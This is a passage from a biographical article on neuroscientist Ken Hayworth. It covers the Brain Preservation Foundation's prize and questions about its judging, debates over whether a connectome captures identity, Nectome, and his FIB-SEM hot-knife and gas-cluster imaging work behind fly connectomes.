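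Hayworth proposed the prize, ran the organisation that awarded it, collected and imaged the samples, and helped judge them. The winning team also had ties to the foundation. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* lists the foundation as a funder of the experiments, and in *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* the lead researcher recalls volunteering for the foundation before deciding to compete. The foundation barred its directors, officers, judges and advisers from entering, but not its volunteers.

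The judging's independence is open to question, because Hayworth badly wanted someone to win and the foundation could award the prize without the agreement of anyone unconnected to it.

There are still good reasons to trust the result. In his proposal, Hayworth had called chemical preservation in plastic potentially the best option for human brains, yet he rejected the plastic-embedded brain and passed the one from cold storage. He put tamper-proof stickers on samples whenever he wasn't watching them, according to the winner's 2026 account, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. The foundation posted its three-dimensional data publicly, and the peer-reviewed journal *Cryobiology* published the method. However, no unconnected laboratory had repeated the work. Hayworth himself asked for this in 2016, in the foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of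 cryonics*.

### Is the wiring enough?

Seung had suggested in 2012 that the idea depends on two claims: that we are our connectomes, and that preservation keeps the connectome intact. Neither preservation nor uploading can work if either claim is false. He told Goldstein that if both are true, immortality becomes plausible but by no means certain. Seung liked this test because scientists could use it to disprove the idea even though they can't yet prove it. The prize produced evidence for the second claim but didn't address the first.

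Olaf Sporns, the neuroscientist who named connectomics, rejects the first claim. "I am not my connectome," he said, adding that a complete map of someone's circuits wouldn't let him read that person like a book. He still sat on the foundation's advisory board because he thought neuroscience needed better ways to preserve brains.

J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, argued that a brain is the signals passing along its connections, not the pattern of the connections. His example was the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system researchers still barely understood more than 25 years after mapping its wiring. The same circuit in the worm could carry signals for opposite responses.

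Hayworth's example of surgical patients who are cooled until their brain signals stop is a decent answer to part of this objection. The patients come back, so the signals can't be the only record of who they are. But they come back because their own cells start up again. Anyone reviving a person from a scan would have to work out how each cell behaves, and Movshon's example of the worm suggests that a wiring diagram doesn't reveal that. Hayworth doesn't claim otherwise. "We can't even download a fruit fly," he told an interviewer quoted in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF in the News*. In another interview he called revival "insanely, insanely difficult."

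David Eagleman, another adviser, worried that copying a brain might require knowing the state and position of individual proteins. He compared a connectome to a street map of Manhattan, which doesn't show what people are doing inside the buildings. Hayworth replies that glutaraldehyde holds important proteins, such as ion channels and receptors, in place, and that researchers can still label many proteins in fixed tissue. This helps his case, but a protein's position isn't the same as its chemical state. The foundation concedes in its *Prize Overview* that nobody knows exactly which molecular features memory needs, and its judges tested only the connectome. Eagleman later sounded more hopeful, saying that the road to uploading looked clear barring "some giant surprise."

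In an online survey of 334 US physicians in October 2025, published in 2026, about 28 per cent found it plausible that preservation could lead to revival, and 47 per cent found it implausible. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for future revival. The Cryonics Society cites a higher median of 40 per cent from neuroscientists, who were estimating whether memories could persist in a well-preserved brain. These estimates are guesses, since nobody has been able to test them. Physicians who knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates, perhaps because they understood it better or because enthusiasts read up on it.

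### Nectome

By the time the foundation announced the rabbit award, the lead researcher had left 21st Century Medicine and founded Nectome to develop ASC for human brains. In March 2018, as the foundation announced the pig award, news spread that Nectome was taking deposits from prospective customers. Neuroscientists were appalled. Futurism quoted Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute as saying, "I can't describe how unethical it is."

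MIT was involved through Edward Boyden's group, which had a subcontract under Nectome's federal grant for work on imaging mouse brains. The MIT Media Lab announced that MIT would end the subcontract, citing the science behind Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements. Much like Eagleman, the lab said that nobody knew which molecules a method had to preserve, or whether a person's consciousness could be recreated. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) noted that Boyden had no personal affiliation with the company.

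Nectome responded that it was still doing research and that "rushing to apply ASC today would be irresponsible," according to Live Science. The following January, the company's founder told STAT that Nectome was focused on preserving long-term memory, not reading it (*After ghoulish allegations, a brain preservation company seeks redemption*).

The foundation had already said in its prize announcement that it did not support offering ASC, or any other preservation method, to human patients. It also said that the pig result cleared the way to develop ASC into a "last resort" medical option. These positions are compatible, but the public might easily have missed the difference, especially when Live Science credited the prize to Nectome instead of 21st Century Medicine.

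### Hayworth's promise

In 2012 Hayworth told Goldstein, "I will not advocate any technique until we have good proof that it works." This fits poorly with his biography on the foundation's website, which describes the foundation as calling for hospitals to implement emergency glutaraldehyde perfusion (sending the fixative through the brain's blood vessels). The wording seems to date from his early years at Janelia, before any whole brain had passed the foundation's test. Perfusion was routine in laboratory animals, but Hayworth told Goldstein that it often failed even in mice.

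Elsewhere Hayworth was usually more careful. The 2010 rules made hospital use conditional on a full demonstration, and *Ken Hayworth* (Danaylov, 2013) describes him as advocating hospital use once somebody had won the prize. But the same page quotes him calling preservation a "lifeboat that people have access to today."

Hayworth did not use the rabbit brain's prize win to push for human use. Asked whether cryonics organisations should start offering ASC, he answered with a "steadfast NO." He wanted other laboratories to repeat the result first, followed by tests under realistic conditions and then clinical trials. Jordan Sparks objected in a comment that trials measure safety and efficacy, and that nobody can measure the efficacy of preservation without reviving someone. The objection exposes an ambiguity in the promise that preservation "works", because Hayworth means that the structure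 survives, while most people would probably mean that the patient survives.

By January 2018 Hayworth was less patient. In *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2018), he urged doctors and scientists to develop ASC into a medical procedure as soon as possible. He still insisted that tests be published before anyone offered the procedure and that patients be told no known method could retrieve the preserved information. But he no longer asked for other laboratories to repeat the original result first. On the whole he kept his promise as he understood it, though the line in the biography is the clearest lapse.

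### What the advocacy cost him

Hayworth told Goldstein that he tried to keep Lichtman out of trouble by keeping the foundation separate from his lab work. In 2011 Hayworth agreed to appear in a Discovery Channel programme about immortality. By his account, Lichtman wouldn't let the crew film him on campus or identify him with Harvard, so the interview took place in Los Angeles.

He also said that a colleague at Janelia had called his interest in preservation and uploading "a significant negative" that delayed his hiring there. Both stories come only from Hayworth. Lichtman didn't answer Goldstein's requests for an interview, and the Janelia colleague is unnamed.

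Hayworth didn't think his views had kept him from getting a job at Harvard, where nobody had discussed a permanent position with him. He seemed more upset that other scientists ignored the question. He wanted them to publish papers explaining why preservation or uploading wouldn't work, but hardly anyone did.

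## Ion-beam imaging at Janelia and present roles, 2012–2026

In 2012 Hayworth moved from Harvard to Janelia, part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research. The move followed a delay in hiring that he attributed to his interest in brain preservation and mind uploading. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's biography, he was a senior scientist at Janelia and worked on extending FIB-SEM to much larger pieces of brain than it could then handle.

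Hayworth already had part of a solution. *Ultrastructurally-smooth thick partitioning and volume stitching for larger-scale connectomics* (Hayworth, Xu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the first experiments took place in Lichtman's lab and all the ion-beam work in Harald Hess's lab at Janelia. Hess's group had custom FIB-SEMs that could run for months with little attention, so Janelia was an obvious place to continue the work.

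### Sharp in every direction, but only for small blocks

A single flat image represents the full thickness of an ATUM section, about 30 nanometres, so the data can be coarse in depth even when the image is very sharp from side to side.

FIB-SEM images a block without cutting it into sections. The electron beam images the top few nanometres, the ion beam removes them, and the cycle repeats. Hayworth and colleagues liken the milling to sandblasting. A diamond knife needs an edge much finer than the section it cuts, but the ion beam can be over a hundred times wider than the layer it removes. Janelia usually images fly brains at 8 nanometres in all three directions.

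This matters most for thin fibres. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the finest fibres in a fruit fly's brain are usually about 50 nanometres across and can be as narrow as 15. A 50-nanometre fibre running parallel to the cut would appear in only one or two ATUM sections but in about six layers of a FIB-SEM image, where both people and tracing software can follow it more easily.

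When an ion beam mills over long distances, streaks and waves build up in the surface. Hayworth and colleagues found the images unacceptable once the block was longer than about 100 micrometres in the direction of the beam. *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* (2017) puts the start of the instability at 60 to 100 micrometres. Even a fly's brain is larger than that, at about 250 micrometres on a side.

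### The hot knife

Hayworth cut the tissue into slabs thin enough for the ion beam and joined the images afterwards. The hard part was making the cuts clean enough that a fibre on one side could be matched to its continuation on the other.

Slicing soft tissue with a vibrating blade did too much damage. Hard resin protects the tissue but crumbles when cut into sections 20 micrometres thick. Decades earlier, a few microscopists had avoided this by warming the surface of the block just enough to soften the resin, but they used metal blades and didn't address the damage to the cut surfaces.

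Hayworth heated a diamond knife instead. About 60 °C worked best, since slabs curled at lower temperatures and distorted at higher ones. Water, the usual lubricant, was useless, and the knife kept sticking and slipping. Oil greatly reduced the sticking, and vibrating the knife from side to side about 30,000 times a second, by a micrometre or less, eliminated what remained.

The operator flattens each slab on a hot plate, embeds it in fresh resin and images it by FIB-SEM. The cut faces are very smooth but slightly wavy, so software finds the edge of the tissue in every image, fits a surface through those edges and shifts the columns of pixels to flatten the face. A person then marks 100 to 200 matching points on the two sides of the cut, and the software warps one side to fit the other.

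Some tissue is still missing at the join. To estimate how much, the team deleted layers from images of intact tissue and compared the resulting jumps with the real one. In a fly brain the loss was about 30 nanometres, or roughly one ATUM section for every 20 micrometres of tissue. The mouse sample may have lost slightly more, since its mismatch score at the join was 5.3, compared with 5.2 for an artificial gap of 40 nanometres.

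The more important test was whether people could follow fibres from one slab into the next. In mouse cortex, the team traced 200 densely packed fibres between slabs. Fly fibres are thinner, so the team expected more trouble and had two people independently trace 406 of them. Eight were too ambiguous for one or both of them to follow, so the success rate was 98 per cent.

That is very good for a single cut, but the patch of fly brain measured only 8 by 12 micrometres, and errors add up over many cuts. If 2 per cent of fibres failed at each join, about a fifth of those crossing 12 joins would fail at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because long fibres tend to be thicker than the fine twigs that cause most of the ambiguity.

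The extra heavy-metal staining that speeds up imaging also makes the block brittle, so it cracks under the hot knife. *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which Hayworth co-authored, describes a decade of work on this trade-off. The heaviest stain let one machine image about 200,000 cubic micrometres a day, over 30 times the original rate, but it suited only samples that needed no slicing, such as the tiny brain of a newly hatched larva. The best stain compatible with the hot knife allowed about 50,000 a day.

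### From half a fly brain to a whole nervous system

The first big result was the "hemibrain", a connectome of a large part of one female fruit fly's central brain. Scheffer and colleagues, a team of more than a hundred that included Hayworth, cut the brain into 37 slabs with an improved hot knife. They imaged 13 consecutive slabs on two customised FIB-SEMs. The map contained around 25,000 neurons and about 20 million synapses between them, and was the largest dense reconstruction at the time.

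Hayworth's slabs were one of several things that made this possible. Xu designed the control hardware and software for the microscopes. Google's software first traced the fibres, and people then spent more than 50 working years correcting the tracing, far less than the group had feared. In the 2017 paper, the group estimated that imaging a complete fly brain would take about five machine-years, and that tracing and proofreading could take 100 to 1,000 times as many years of human work.

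The team saved some of that labour by leaving parts of the map incomplete. In the best-covered regions, both partners had been traced for about 85 per cent of the sites where a synapse delivers its signal, compared with 16 per cent in the worst. Simulating a brain from its wiring diagram would also require information that was hard to get from the images. FIB-SEM doesn't reliably detect direct electrical connections between neurons, so the map omits them, and the researchers couldn't readily tell whether a given synapse excites or inhibits the next cell.

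By 2025 researchers had applied the same approach to the fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, roughly its equivalent of a spinal cord. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025) describes how they sliced the cord crosswise, then turned the remaining block, embedded it again and sliced the brain from side to side. The knife moved at 0.05 millimetres a second, half its speed in the original experiments.

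This produced 66 slabs, 31 from the cord and 35 from the brain. Seven FIB-SEMs imaged them over the course of a year, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025). The imaged volume was 0.082 cubic millimetres, of which 0.054 was tissue.

As of 2026, complete maps still existed only for nervous systems up to about the size of a fly's. Janelia's list of publications, *Biblio*, includes a *Nature* paper from that year on a connectome of a brain and nerve cord together, and a first draft of the nervous system of a female fly larva. Maps of mammalian brains cover only pieces, such as the cubic millimetre of human cortex from Lichtman's lab. According to Lu and colleagues, a fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons, a thousandth as many as a mouse's.

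The hot knife alone won't close that gap. A cubic millimetre is a billion cubic micrometres, so at 50,000 a day:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20,000 days

The imaging would take about 55 years on one microscope, or about eight years on seven. A lab can divide hot-knife slabs among as many microscopes as it can afford, but each microscope still scans with a single electron beam.

### Milling a whole wafer at once

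Some newer microscopes scan with many beams in parallel. The Scientist's *The Expansion of Volume Electron Microscopy* describes a 61-beam model that is nearly 100 times as fast as a conventional SEM. But these machines are fast only on wide, flat samples, and a focused ion beam can't polish anything that wide.

Hayworth's second method, gas cluster ion beam SEM (GCIB-SEM), replaces the focused beam with a broad one. Janelia's *Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* explains the procedure. The operator cuts the tissue into sections between 100 nanometres and a micrometre thick and lays them on a silicon wafer. The microscope images the top of every section, then a spray of argon clusters, each about 2,000 atoms, strikes the whole wafer at a shallow angle and removes a few nanometres from all the sections at once. The cycle repeats until the sections are gone, and software stitches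 them into one volume. The atoms in a cluster share its energy, so each hits gently and the beam can remove a thin layer without penetrating deeply.

In *Gas cluster ion beam SEM for imaging of large tissue samples* (2020), Hayworth, Peale and colleagues reported a resolution better than 10 nanometres in all directions. They said depth resolution was at least three times better than in existing section-based workflows. One demonstration at Janelia covered three sections of fly brain, each a micrometre thick, with voxels of 6 × 6 × 4 nanometres. The prototype used an ordinary single-beam microscope.

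The new method cuts a cubic millimetre into 1,000 sections, each a micrometre thick, while ATUM needs about 33,000 at 30 nanometres. Thicker sections are also less likely to wrinkle or tear. The finer depth resolution needn't produce more data. With voxels of 8 nanometres on every side, a cubic millimetre has about 2 × 10¹⁵ of them, about as many as ATUM produces at 4 × 4 × 30 nanometres. Like FIB-SEM, the method destroys the tissue. It also leaves many more joins than the hot knife, one every micrometre at best instead of one every 20.

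The expected gain in speed depends on pairing the method with a multibeam microscope. Scanning that would take one standard SEM more than six years would take 61 beams about three or four weeks, if they sustained the rate reported in *The Scientist*. Milling would add to that time. At 4 nanometres a pass, each micrometre-thick section needs 250 rounds, so slow milling or wafer handling could cancel much of the gain. Janelia had a 61-beam microscope and was working on combining it with the method, but a demonstration on three sections is weak evidence of how reliably the process would work on a thousand.

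On its licensing page, *GCIB-SEM*, Janelia credits the technology with contributing to the hemibrain. This looks like a mistake, or at least a generous reading, since Scheffer and colleagues describe using only hot-knife slabs and FIB-SEM to image the brain. In late 2022 Lu and colleagues still wrote that gas cluster milling might speed up future work. The institute has a US patent on the method, dated November 2021 according to USPTO.report, with Hayworth as first inventor alongside Hess, David Peale and Xu. So far the hot knife has been much more useful than gas cluster milling.

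Hayworth's most recent listed paper, among Janelia's publications for 2026, is a microscopy study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of a mutation in SYNJ1, a gene linked to Parkinson's disease. It examines the long fibres that carry dopamine to the striatum and deteriorate in Parkinson's. The researchers found swollen or otherwise abnormal fibres and suggest that endocytosis, the process by which nerve endings recycle their membrane, had failed catastrophically. Yumei Wu is the first author and Pietro De Camilli the last, with Hayworth, Hess and Xu among the others.

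### A prize for reading a memory

The earlier preservation prize had not settled whether Seung's other condition holds, that people are their connectomes. Hayworth addressed this question in a plan for a second prize, run by the foundation.

In *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, Hayworth (2019) proposed four $25,000 awards a year for ten years, $1 million in all, for research on memory, brain preservation and connectomics. Each year the foundation would publish at least ten finalists for public comment and consult a committee of neuroscientists, but it would again make the final choice itself.

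His case for the wiring starts from synapses on dendritic spines, small bumps on the receiving branches of a neuron. Several memory systems, including those for events, habits and fear, seem to store memories by strengthening or weakening these synapses. A larger spine generally has more receptors and passes a stronger signal. An electron microscope shows spine size, so a good enough map should show the strength of a connection as well as its existence.

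This argument is reasonable, though Hayworth wrote that the evidence was "nowhere near sufficient" to prove it and cited a possible exception from 2014. It also needs adjusting for the fly, the animal he has done most to map. Fly synapses are much more uniform in size than those of mammals, according to Scheffer and colleagues, and flies strengthen a connection by adding synapses in parallel. Researchers would therefore have to count a fly's synapses instead of measuring them.

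The Brain Preservation Foundation's main prize is now the Memory Decoding Challenge. Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation* describes it as $100,000 for the first person to decode a "non-trivial" memory using only a static map of the synapses, without watching the cells fire. Hayworth's 2019 plan gave a mouse's memory of a frightening sound as an example of a simple but non-trivial memory. The podcast Brain Inspired still described the prize as available when it ran a recording of the foundation's 2025 panel. The panellists discussed what should count as a non-trivial memory, or even as a memory, and how much the slow manual correction of connectomes was holding the field back.

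There are smaller awards for progress along the way. In July 2025, the Carboncopies Foundation invited people to discuss and nominate papers (*Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize*), and it planned to present the prizes that November alongside the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. Nominees had to fit the decoding challenge, a narrower scope than the three categories of 2019.

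A win would be evidence for Hayworth's view, especially if the winners had worked out what the animal learned without being told, though it would concern only one memory in one animal. A long run of failures would be harder to interpret. The map might leave out molecules that hold the missing information, or researchers might not yet know how to read the information it contains. Hayworth allowed for the first possibility in his plan, writing that a negative answer should lead to maps with the important molecules labelled.

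### Roles as of December 2026

Hayworth's most recent dated roles are in memory decoding. In 2025, Brain Inspired described him as running Aspirational Neuroscience, which the Brain Preservation Foundation calls its "nonprofit community of practice" for neuroscientists. The community awards prizes and holds events at the Society for Neuroscience meeting.

He also helps run the Memory Decoding Journal Club, which meets online every other Tuesday to discuss new research. In *Memory Decoding Journal Club*, the Carboncopies Foundation describes the club as a joint production with the Aspirational Neuroscience Prize. Carboncopies is a nonprofit devoted to whole brain emulation, founded by the computational neuroscientist Randal Koene. Its July 2025 notice lists Hayworth, Koene and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston as hosts but lists no position for Hayworth at Carboncopies.

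The other two titles are harder to date. The Brain Preservation Foundation's biography calls Hayworth its president and co-founder and a senior scientist at Janelia, but it is undated and still uses the campus's old name, Janelia Farm. The Parkinson's paper shows that he was still publishing with Janelia colleagues in 2026, but it doesn't confirm his job title, and papers often appear well after the work is done.
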